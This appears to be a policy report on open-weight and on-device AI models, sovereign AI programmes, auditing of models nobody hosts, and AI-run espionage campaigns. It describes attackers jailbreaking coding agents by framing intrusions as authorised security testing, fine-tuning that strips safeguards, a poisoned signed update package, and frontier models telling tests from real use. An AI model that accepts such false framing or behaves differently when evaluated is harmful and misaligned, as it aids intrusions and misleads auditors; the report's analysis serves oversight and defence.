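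The lag was six or seven months on two sets of exam questions and on the Artificial Analysis index, but 12 months on Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the analysis. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longer lag on Arena fits that warning, though voters may also prefer large models for other reasons, such as their style.

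Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work through late October 2026, contains no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The largest open-weight models, which need servers, were about three months behind in December 2026 by Raschka's count.

More recently, the laptop article, published in May 2026, tracked the best open-weight model that would run at five tokens per second or faster on the most expensive MacBook Pro. That laptop had 128 GB of memory throughout the two years, yet the best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 (Llama 3 70B, May 2024) to 47 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, May 2026). The improvement came almost entirely from better models and compression. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needs only 15 GB, so a much cheaper machine can run a model that is nearly as good.

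The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison is weak because a score of 47 does not mean a model is 4.7 times as capable as one that scores 10. The article also gives no scores for closed models, so it cannot show how far laptop models trail the frontier.

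The article's account of the steps in between is also doubtful. It lists Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 points, as the best choice in March 2025, although by its own figures an older Qwen model had 16. It also omits QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released that month. Epoch's data, from an earlier version of the index, put QwQ-32B only one point behind the smaller of the two models OpenAI published in August 2025. Progress was probably steadier than the article's jump from 14 to 33 suggests.

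The scores also come from full-precision models on servers. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy loses one to three points and that the heavily compressed DeepSeek model loses slightly more. Long conversations use up memory and cut the laptop's speed by 30 to 50% after about 10,000 tokens.

Small models also make mistakes that don't show up in a single score. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) tested Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory. The models succeeded in nearly every attempt at routine tasks such as calling tools or extracting data from sentences. The smallest version got only two of six text-matching patterns right, or three when it reasoned before answering. The largest version solved all ten coding problems without reasoning but only five with it.

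Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the policy conclusion that any capability that appears at the frontier will probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That forecast is reasonable for tasks that resemble the benchmarks but less reliable for long autonomous work, which needs many tokens. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per run for its simulated attack on a company network. A home machine that writes 50 tokens per second would take 23 days to produce that many, although much of the total is usually text that the model rereads, which is faster. The forecast also applies more to people who own an expensive graphics card than to the billions of personal computer users whom Epoch mentions.

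### When the maker controls the model

A regulator's position can differ greatly depending on whether a device's maker supplied the model or the user chose it, even when the models are the same size and run on similar laptops.

Apple decides which model its devices get, which devices qualify and when the model changes. Many apps depend on these decisions because, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026), memory and download limits make it impractical for most apps to include their own multi-billion-parameter model. MacRumors reports that macOS 27, the 2026 version of Apple's Mac operating system, no longer has a single switch to turn off Apple's AI features. A volunteer wrote a program that removes the models and stops the Mac from downloading them again. Apple can also make features available country by country, and in October it announced that a test version of its iPhone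 software would turn on some AI features in China.

A regulator therefore has a company to approach. It can demand Apple's training and test records, ask for access to the weights, and order a correction, which Apple can send as an update, though not to devices that stay offline. It can also buy the product and test it before and after each update. Apple can't supply a record of each request, as a closed provider could, because the phone answers without contacting a server.

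Independent researchers have fewer options. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so Simon studied the model from outside, recording which parts of its files the Mac read, how much memory and power the model used, and how it answered. These measurements can show how the design works, but not what the weights contain or what Apple trained them on.

### Why local processing does not guarantee privacy

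Makers promote on-device models as private because personal data can stay on the device. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local processing determines only where the computation happens. An assistant built into the operating system may read someone's calendar, email and drafts to prepare for a meeting. It could combine them to infer something none of them stated, such as a colleague's illness, then store the inference or put it in a message. This would harm the colleague's privacy even if all the computing took place on the laptop.

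Other people can also gain access to data that never leaves the device. Microsoft's Recall saves searchable snapshots of a Windows user's screen and, according to Microsoft's documentation, stores and analyses them locally. An abusive partner who shares the computer could search the snapshots. An employer that manages the machine may have access to logs, and a court could compel a journalist to hand over the snapshot index.

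Chung and Badhe used public documentation to score four systems from 0 to 3 on five questions. The systems were Recall, Google's Gemini Nano on Android, the programming interface to Apple's on-device model, and Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests that need a larger model. All four scored 1 on limiting the data they draw on and 1 on keeping different parts of a person's life apart. The documentation didn't give enough information to score any of them on how they handle outside tools and transfers to remote servers.

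Chung and Badhe based these scores on documents and ran no tests on devices. Both work for Google, whose system was one of the four, and the only outside check came from a colleague there. Their argument does not depend on the scores, though, and a regulator could use it to decide what to require from the maker: logs of what left the device and when the system told the user, evidence that deletion also removes summaries and search indexes, and a comparison of data flows before and after each update.

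In addition to a privacy policy for Private Cloud Compute, Apple has published records that identify the server software and an environment for inspecting that software. An independent examination covered how Apple sets up the servers. This evidence does not establish that a phone sent only the data needed for a request.

### When the user installs the model

Lasn set up a local model with one command. The program, llama.cpp, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face the first time and then ran them from disk without an internet connection, an account or per-token fees.

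A regulator can inspect a model like this more fully than Apple's, because it can download the published weights, run any test on them, and fine-tune them to see how easily the safeguards come off, all without the developer's permission. But to learn how a particular person used or modified the model, investigators would need the device it ran on, and they could recover past conversations only if the software had saved them.

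A private server lies between these cases. A hospital or bank that hosts an open-weight model has premises, staff and records, so a regulator that knows about the server can ask which version it runs, who has changed it, and what the logs contain. Outsiders can find and count such servers only if their owners have left them reachable from the internet.

Organisations that cut their systems off from outside networks still have to update them. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested which attacks on such updates a device can detect by itself. They ran small Qwen models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with networking off. The models answered from a collection of reference documents that the owner could replace with a digitally signed package. Checking the signature and that the files were unaltered stopped only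 three of nine attacks. Further checks on version and expiry caught the other six, some of which used genuine packages that were out of date or that the publisher had revoked.

None of those checks caught a package with a valid signature and false contents. The researchers planted wrong answers to 30 questions that the system had answered correctly. The system then got all 30 wrong and gave the planted answer to 14 of them. An inspector who examined only the model's weights would have missed the false information, because it was in the documents.

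## National AI programmes and the models they build on

A government can buy its own hardware, choose an AI model and run it under its own rules. Governments call this sovereign AI, but they use the term for very different projects. South Korea has funded a model trained from scratch, Poland has adapted a French one, and Abu Dhabi has hired an American company to run a cloud on its territory. Each government controls some parts of the system and depends on foreign suppliers for the rest.

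### Six layers of control

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls this mixture "partial sovereignty" and argues that debates about full independence or full openness miss how countries actually build AI. Examining each part of an AI system separately makes it easier to see what a state controls.

| Layer | What control gives a state | Who usually holds it outside the United States and China |
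|---|---|---|
| Chips | It can expand without a foreign government's permission | American designers, above all Nvidia |
| Data centres | It decides whose work runs there and under whose law | The state or a local company, often with an American cloud operator |
| Base model | It knows the training data and can make a successor | Meta, Mistral, Google or Alibaba; a few states train their own |
| Fine-tuning data | It shapes the model's language and local knowledge | The state, its universities or local companies |
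| Inference | Nobody abroad can read requests or cut off access | The state, if it has both weights and hardware; otherwise a foreign provider |
| Rules of use | It decides who may use the model and for what | The state, within the model's licence and any conditions on the chips |

How soon the loss of a foreign AI supplier harms a country depends on whether the supplier provided access to a model, open weights or chips. A ministry that uses a foreign company's model over the internet can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did after the American export order of June 2026. A ministry running its own copy of a foreign open-weight model would keep that model after such an order, but a year later it might have no newer one to move to. Imported chips keep working after the seller's government bans further sales, so the state is affected only when they fail or it needs more.

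A national data centre therefore gives a country time more than it gives independence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that governments building data centres to escape American cloud companies end up depending on American chips and servers instead. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

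### What governments are building, and why

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, launched in April 2026, counts national AI projects outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategy and substantial public investment in computing, models or data. The first edition covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, one of its authors writes in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The August update covered 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), and two in five of those countries had only one project.

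CNAS classes 59% of national AI projects as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data. Investment is much more concentrated than the projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a better guide to what countries hope to build than to what they have running.

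CSET sorts the motives of five countries into national interest (security and economic growth), technological sovereignty (control over data and infrastructure) and soft power (influence through culture and values). It puts the United States and China under national interest, France under technological sovereignty, Singapore under soft power, and India under all three.

A government's motive affects which layers of the AI stack it spends on. France wants to rely less on both American and Chinese technology, so it supports Mistral, European data centres and young chip designers, and President Macron has called for a European preference in public procurement. Singapore wants models that represent Southeast Asian languages better, and it builds them while using American and Chinese cloud companies. India funds models in its own languages but runs much of its AI work on Amazon, Microsoft and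 Google servers. CSET drew on official documents and leaders' speeches, so it describes governments' stated motives.

Fear of being cut off has probably grown since the examples CSET describes. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the main reaction abroad to the American order in June 2026 was about a US "kill switch" rather than the models' dangerous abilities.

### South Korea trains its own

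In December 2025 a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom produced the model A.X K1 under a programme of South Korea's science ministry. According to CNAS, it has a mixture-of-experts design with 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for each token. The consortium trained it for about 73 days on roughly 10 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, Korean documents and synthetic text. Training began on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and ended on 1,536. SK Telecom bought the chips itself and two government agencies gave grants, but the total budget is undisclosed.

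Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. If the consortium trained on its text only once, training A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, which is 65 times the size of the Korean cluster.

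South Korea has a base model whose training data its own companies chose, and its engineers now know how to make another. The country still depends on American chips, although the consortium behind the model includes a Korean chip designer, Rebellions. The consortium published the weights under a licence that allows anyone to modify and sell them. At 4 bits per weight they take up about 260 GB, so an organisation with a large enough server can run the national model without South Korean permission.

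According to CNAS, every national model trained from scratch is far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the result beat Meta's Llama Scout at that task. The comparison covers only one task and one other model, which was not at the frontier. But a canton that cannot send its documents to a foreign company could not use a better model that runs only on that company's servers.

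### Poland, Bulgaria and Rio de Janeiro adapt someone else's

Most governments with a model project start from an open-weight model made abroad. Their engineers download the base model and continue training it on text in the national language. They then train it on sample questions with good answers and test it against the original. The base already has general knowledge and some command of many languages, so the government pays only to add what is missing. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost at single-digit millions of dollars per model.

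Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025, and Bulgaria's BgGPT are both built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, according to Consensus Drift. Each country can keep running its version if Mistral goes out of business, but neither chose the text Mistral trained on. Any gaps or errors the base model learned from that text stay in the national model unless fine-tuning happens to correct them.

Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen within days of the American order in June 2026. Lawfare, a law and national security site, presents the release as a response to the order. A city could hardly plan, train and test a model that quickly, so the order can at most explain when Rio published it.

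National programmes depend on a small number of base models. Consensus Drift counted 36 uses of a base model across 23 projects up to January 2026, with some projects using several. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Qwen for five and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper for three. Chinese base models have spread since. CNAS now finds Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE, and Kazakhstan built its national model with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI.

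Lawfare has also compared China's open models with its telecoms exports of twenty years ago. Ethiopia accepted cheap Chinese network equipment, then needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is weak for the weights alone, because a government can keep its copy for free and later fine-tune a different model. It is stronger when the weights come with hardware. CSET reports that Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, combining its models with on-premises hardware. A government that buys this package can host its AI locally but may still need Zhipu to maintain and expand it.

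### Abu Dhabi pays for a cloud at home

Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud is meant to run government and regulated businesses on AI without sensitive data leaving the emirate. It has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to CNAS. A government department sponsors it, Oracle operates it, the consultancy Deloitte handles the implementation, and the local company G42 provides underlying infrastructure through its subsidiary Core42.

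That budget would pay for a much larger cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips cost $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each, whereas Abu Dhabi's budget works out at nearly $900,000 per chip. Most of the money must go on something else, presumably cloud services and moving government departments onto them, or on chips still to come. Investment totals are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a country has acquired.

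The UAE develops its Falcon models domestically, but K2-Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A few months earlier, the UAE had announced a large American-backed data centre project, for which it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The country's flagship AI effort thus relied on the United States for chips and on China for a base model, and either government could make further development harder.

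### Spreading capability or moving it

These programmes have done little to change who has the most computing power. CNAS puts 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI in the United States and China, and CSET puts their shares at 75% and 15% respectively. The CNAS figure comes from Epoch AI data of June 2025 on the location of AI chip clusters. The data predate the Abu Dhabi cloud and don't show who rents the machines, but the newer national projects are too small to change these shares much. South Korea used 1,536 chips for its model, and a new section of a French national supercomputer has 112. Colossus 2, a data centre of the American company SpaceXAI, has about 550,000.

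The planned campus in the UAE is unusually large. Its five gigawatts could power about 30 clusters of 100,000 chips, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for electricity use. If the developers finish it, a good deal of the world's AI computing power will be in the Gulf. But the chips and much of the expertise will still be American, and the US will still be able to withhold more chips, so the campus would do more to move capability than to spread it.

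National AI programmes make it easier for models to spread. In Consensus Drift's count, 43 of 50 national model projects had released their weights or promised to, 11 of them with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use. Each release adds to the models anyone can download, but it adds little to what a malicious user can do, because stronger open-weight models are already available and a Polish or Thai version of Llama starts with Llama's abilities. National programmes mainly extend what models can do in neglected languages, and they give more countries people who can adapt and run models.

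National AI programmes shift control over how AI is used. A ministry that switches from a foreign company's model to one on its own server is no longer subject to that company's oversight, even if the new model is much weaker.

### Why most states could run a strong model but not train one

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can secure control over inference, but that those without an existing AI industry can't train frontier models. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for running open-weight or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year to test models and train staff. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020 and should pass a billion dollars by 2027. Frontier training also requires researchers whom most countries don't have and electricity supplies that take years to build.

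A state that waits can train a model of a given ability more cheaply. Better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed about every eight months, so matching today's models should take roughly an eighth as much in two years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. They compiled their cost figures from other people's estimates and present them as orders of magnitude. The figure for inference also depends heavily on the number of users, because an entire civil service would need far more chips than a small team to run the same weights.

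They concede that a model that lags the frontier provides only the minimum needed for cyber defence. Sorting security logs and reviewing code don't require the best model available, but a country is at a disadvantage if its attackers have better models than its defenders. They therefore want states to run their own models and also negotiate guaranteed access to foreign frontier models.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, sets out a more ambitious case for national frontier models. If the best systems confer a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies cannot rely on access to American models, then a country needs a frontier model of its own whatever the cost, and anything less would be "sovereignty theatre". Leicht accepts the logic but has doubts about the premises, since countries just behind the frontier might do well enough and the United States might prove more dependable than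 the argument assumes.

Consensus Drift lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as trying to train frontier models from scratch. The European Union wants to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One of those sites would meet Woodward and Rogoyski's standard for 2026, but the frontier will have advanced by the time it is running.

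If a few months' delay does little harm, a state can wait for someone to publish a strong model and then run it, which is far cheaper than racing to build its own. Given how far open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones, this is a good strategy for translation, office work and most research. It is riskier for cyber defence, because the best closed models were still far ahead of Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated company network. Leicht's conclusion holds only if such gaps are decisive in many fields at once, and so far there is little evidence that they are. Waiting also works only while others keep publishing strong models.

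### If new base models stop appearing

The companies that supply most of the base models have become less willing to publish their best ones. Consensus Drift reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the closed Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", after an internal review found that its chemical and biological abilities exceeded Meta's high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied. One company's safety decision can deprive a dozen national programmes of the model they expected to build on next. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed.

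The Chinese government may restrict the supply as well. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that could cover the weights of the country's most powerful models, though not open-source technology already in the public domain (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). CNAS (2026) sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights, and discusses the consequences for other countries in *A Closing Door on Open Weights*.

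If new open-weight base models stopped becoming available, national models already in use would keep working, because the governments hold the weights. Engineers could still fine-tune them, add reference documents and repair some faults, but they could not easily raise the general ability inherited from the base model. A programme that started three months behind the frontier would be about 15 months behind after a year, and its staff would be defending systems against attackers with newer tools.

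Some governments would then switch to another supplier. Mistral remains a candidate, although Consensus Drift's 2025 data show no new national project building on its models after PLLuM in February. Morocco has partnered with it to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. Other governments might pool their money or use models that states have trained from scratch, such as A.X K1. Those models would keep improving as training became cheaper, but they would start well behind the best Chinese models.

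Companies are still releasing strong open-weight models, including Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon in November and December. National programmes are more likely to face a narrower choice of open models than none at all, with companies publishing small or older models and selling access to their best. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to assume that policy can change the availability of any particular open model, and so to store lawfully obtained weights and keep the capacity to run them. Storing weights costs little, but it preserves only the abilities a model has on the day a government saves it.

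### When the state supervises itself

A government that runs its own model has powers that a regulator rarely gets over a private company. As owner or paying customer, it can demand the weights, training records and logs, order a correction, or switch the system off. Woodward and Rogoyski count the legal power to audit deployed systems among the forms of sovereignty that almost any state can afford.

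A government may be reluctant to use its regulatory powers against its own model. When a regulator finds a fault in a company's product, it can fine the company and take some credit for catching the fault. Finding a fault in a model that the government paid for, built its services around and announced as a national achievement would embarrass the government and could disrupt its own work.

South Korea offers a mild example of an agency evaluating a project it supports. CNAS lists the National Information Society Agency as both a grant agency for A.X K1 and the national benchmark evaluator. The agency had a stake in the project's success, and a buyer relying on the score would want to know that. It may still have scored the model fairly, and it may simply have had the right experts for the job.

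South Korea reduced the problem by publishing the weights, so anyone can repeat the benchmarks. But if officials used the model to refuse someone a benefit, that person would need the officials' instructions to the model, the documents used and the case record, all of which the ministry would hold.

National AI models are hardest for outsiders to check when the state keeps them closed. Consensus Drift found only three clearly closed projects among its 50: Brazil's SoberanIA at launch, Oman's Moein for internal government use, and an administrative pilot in Vietnam. The true number is probably higher, because the index relies on public information and governments have the strongest reasons to hide military and intelligence systems. The EU's AI Act also excludes these systems.

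Foreign suppliers sometimes provide a partial check on a state's use of AI. Because Abu Dhabi relies on Oracle and American chips, the US government can attach conditions to the system and ask an American company about it. Its conditions for the UAE have concerned exports and ties with China, so they do little to help a resident with a complaint about an official decision. Outside governments also have less of this leverage over a state that controls more layers of its AI system.

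A state can restore some independence by giving the testing to a body that neither funds nor uses the model, such as a national audit office, and publishing the results. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of tens of millions of dollars a year would be enough to pay for independent testing. Finding testers may be harder, because in a small country many of the people able to evaluate the national model will have helped build it.

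## Auditing and monitoring models that no provider runs

An independent body testing the AI of a government or other organisation could examine the model, the system around it, or how people use it. The model is the set of weights. The system includes the operator's standing instructions to the model, the documents it uses, filters on its input and output, and any software it can operate. Use means the actual requests, the answers, and what people did with them. A benefits office could have an accurate model that is given out-of-date rules, or a good system whose occasional wrong answers officials approve without checking. An auditor who looked only at the weights would miss both faults.

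Publishing a model's weights makes the model much easier for outsiders to audit, but the systems that run it and their use become harder to audit, because copies run in many places and nobody keeps central records of them.

### Testing the weights

The provider of a closed service can change the model being tested without notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, scores changed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both the old and the updated GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. An auditor with downloaded weights can store the exact version tested, so another auditor can check the result years later.

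When a closed service refuses a dangerous request, a tester also can't tell whether the developer trained the model to refuse or a separate filter blocked the request. This difference matters before an open-weight release, because the filter would stay on the developer's servers. A tester who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and see how it responds.

A downloaded model gives the probability of every possible next token, while chat services return only text. For a medical tool, those probabilities help a tester estimate how far to trust a diagnosis. Asking the model how confident it is isn't a substitute, because its stated confidence may not match the probabilities behind its answer. Researchers can also study activity inside the network, although Michaelov and colleagues conclude that weights are only sometimes enough for this. Explaining why a model acquired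 a behavior may require the training data or code, which most open-weight developers don't release.

Auditors who have a model's weights can also test how much harm it could do if misused. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary tests, in which an auditor types questions and reads the replies, show only the minimum harm a model might do. An auditor gets closer to the maximum by modifying the model as a malicious user would, for example by fine-tuning it for hacking, and measuring the result. Staff of the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with staff of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so an open-weight company has backed a much more demanding test than most buyers would think to request.

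Permission to test a model is of little use without the hardware to run it, and most outsiders would have to test a model as large as Kimi K3 through a hosting company. The host may have compressed the weights or chosen different settings, and either can change how the model behaves. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report their hardware and software along with their results. Even a careful audit can make a model look better than it is, because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

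### Systems and logs in private hands

When Anthropic looked for biological misuse of Claude, it could search a month of records it already held. Z.ai has no comparable records for the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people run, so it couldn't tell whether one of those copies had harmed a patient.

To examine a system built on an open-weight model, an auditor must first find out who deployed it and then go to them. Unless a law required particular records, the auditor depends on whatever logs the deployer kept to learn how people used the system. The deployer could also have deleted embarrassing logs, whereas customers of a closed service can't delete the provider's copy.

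Providers of closed models also have a narrow view of real use, as Tse and colleagues accept. A provider might see the requests from a bank's loan software but not whether the bank followed the answers. Still, a provider can connect suspicious requests from different customers, which no single deployer of an open-weight model can do.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for misuse indirectly, by looking at how people abuse similar models on closed services, monitoring the derivatives that people publish on hosting platforms, and sharing incident reports. They don't expect these methods to restore what developers lose by publishing the weights. Monitoring public derivatives could still be useful, because most people lack the skill to strip a model's safeguards. They depend on a skilled team to do it and upload the result, which a platform can find.

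### Why a good result does not carry over to derivatives

An audit covers one set of weights, so its findings may not hold after fine-tuning changes them. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which common, harmless training datasets made models less safe. One likely reason is that such datasets contain many helpful answers and few refusals. A bank that fine-tuned a model on customer service transcripts could make it more willing to help with any request, including fraudulent ones.

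Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker doesn't have to write them, because the model can produce them when prompted. Developers are working on safeguards that resist this, but current methods often fail after a few steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Auditing a small member of a model family is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with the largest.

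Tse and colleagues want developers to test a range of possible derivatives before release and to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the training method, the model's design or the tools it can use. A developer can do this for its own versions, but after release, people it doesn't know make the changes, and many of them have no safety staff. A hospital could at least run the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, which would reveal a large loss of safeguards with little effort. This would not show what a determined attacker could do with the model, but the hospital has more reason to worry about its own staff and patients.

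Models derived from a base model inherit its faults more readily than its good audit results. Tse and colleagues warn that a bias or exploitable weakness in a popular base model could cause the same failure in many products at once. A serious fault found in a base model is therefore a reason to check every derivative, but a clean audit is only weak evidence that the derivatives are safe.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

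Anyone who wants to warn deployers about a faulty base model needs to know which models were built from it. Uploaders often name the base model, but they can leave it out or give a false one.

Comparing weights is the most direct way to check whether one model derives from another. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. The tester needs both sets of weights, and the comparison is harder if someone has merged several models, removed parts of one or retrained it heavily.

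If the suspect model is available only through a website, a tester can send the same prompts to it and to the model it may derive from, measure how often they produce the same words, and compare this with how often unrelated models agree. Unrelated models agree quite often because they were trained on much of the same text, so the tester has to decide how much agreement counts as evidence, and any threshold will produce some errors. Distillation makes this harder, since a model trained on another's output may answer like it without containing any of its weights.

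Developers can also build identifying signals into a model before release. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text the model generates. A fingerprint is a signal, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt, that should survive in models derived from the original. Tse and colleagues report that both are harder to sustain in an open-weight model than in a closed service. People who run the model themselves can switch off a watermark applied during text generation, and further training or editing can weaken a signal in the weights. Neither method helps with models already released without a watermark or fingerprint.

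A test with a low error rate can still make many mistakes when a platform applies it to every model it hosts. Suppose a test detects 90% of a model's descendants and wrongly flags only 1% of unrelated models. On a platform with 100,000 models, 500 of them descendants, it would find 450 and wrongly flag 995, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be descendants. The platform could use the test to decide which uploads to examine more closely, but deleting every flagged model would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. The 50 descendants it missed would probably include those whose makers had tried hardest to hide their origin.

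None of these tests works on a model that nobody outside can reach. For private copies, investigators usually have to start from the harm.

### Two espionage campaigns

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign on its service. It named the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers built software around Anthropic's coding agent and convinced the model that it was doing defensive security tests. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. A small number of intrusions succeeded.

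The model's training did not stop the attack, so catching it depended on Anthropic monitoring its service. The model's part in the campaign went through Anthropic's servers, including the false story and the results the model invented, which the operators had to check by hand. An outsider probably could not have estimated the model's share of the work.

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, a free program that gives language models hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and that CrowdStrike traced a single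 ARTEX control server to attacks in at least 14 countries.

CrowdStrike discovered the campaign when its threat hunters saw attacks coming from that control server from October 17 onwards, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The server intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, target lists and transcripts of the agents' work, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. Without that mistake, CrowdStrike would still have seen the intrusions but might never have learned which model the attackers used. Even with the transcripts, it could not identify the second model.

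How much a security company sees also depends on where its software is installed. In one case the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The number of organisations compromised is also uncertain. In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine, but it told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, including intrusions it inferred with moderate confidence. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the main press account cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

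CrowdStrike found the campaign quickly and published its report 12 days after the first attacks it had seen from the server. It could warn victims and help them defend themselves, but it could not cut off the attackers' access to DeepSeek, as a provider in Anthropic's position could by closing their accounts. The campaign was still active when CyberScoop wrote about it.

The comparison is less clean because no one has established where the DeepSeek model ran. A single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have cut its costs by running models on its own equipment. If it used DeepSeek's service instead, DeepSeek would have seen about as much of the attack as Anthropic saw of GTG-1002, and could have closed the account. American investigators would then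 have needed help from a Chinese company, which is a different problem from having no provider.

In November, the security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign that is a better example of a model that no provider could monitor. Help Net Security reports that the attackers, who targeted educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, ran the model on their own control server. The software on the victims' machines contained no AI and only carried out commands. Kaspersky found these commands familiar and concluded that AI doesn't yet make such attacks fundamentally harder to detect. However, the attackers took only three to four days to go from installing the agent to controlling administrator accounts.

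Defenders can therefore catch many AI-run intrusions without knowing which model is behind them. They can recognise automation by its speed. With ARTEX, CrowdStrike saw more than 1,500 commands an hour, against up to 40 from a person at a keyboard. But to find out whether a particular release made attacks easier, a government has to identify the model, and the victims' computers may hold no trace of it.

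Investigators sometimes get that information from the attackers' own machines. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most used on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations. They were cheap and capable, and showed no visible safeguards when attackers described the work as authorised security testing. This evidence covers only installations that investigators managed to examine, so it may not represent more careful groups.

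Provider logs can also mislead investigators. Amazon's decoy computers, which record attacks, captured activity from ARTEX agents in October and early November. The most prominent campaign stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used those models to search for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). A provider's records would at first point to the customer whose key the attackers had stolen. Attackers can also use several models at once, in which case any one provider would see only part of the operation. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who relied on DeepSeek but had set up several other models, including Qwen.

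### Counting servers from outside

Some companies scan the whole internet for particular kinds of software by trying to connect to public addresses and identifying programs by how they respond. These scans can find privately run model servers, because common programs for running open-weight models respond in recognisable ways. They can also find attack tools. The FBI reported that in early November 2026 researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles open to the public internet, a count from the scanning company Censys.

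That number counts consoles for controlling attacks. Because these consoles may send their requests to a model on somebody else's servers, the number is a poor measure of how many people host their own models. The FBI also expected the true number of ARTEX installations to be much higher, since a scan cannot detect systems behind firewalls or on private networks.

Scans for model servers have the same weakness. They would miss a hospital that follows ordinary security practice, or a laptop whose owner runs a model for personal use. The servers they find belong disproportionately to people who set them up carelessly, so they are a poor sample of private AI use. Scans can also overcount, because one organisation may run several servers, addresses change, and some of the machines are researchers' decoys.

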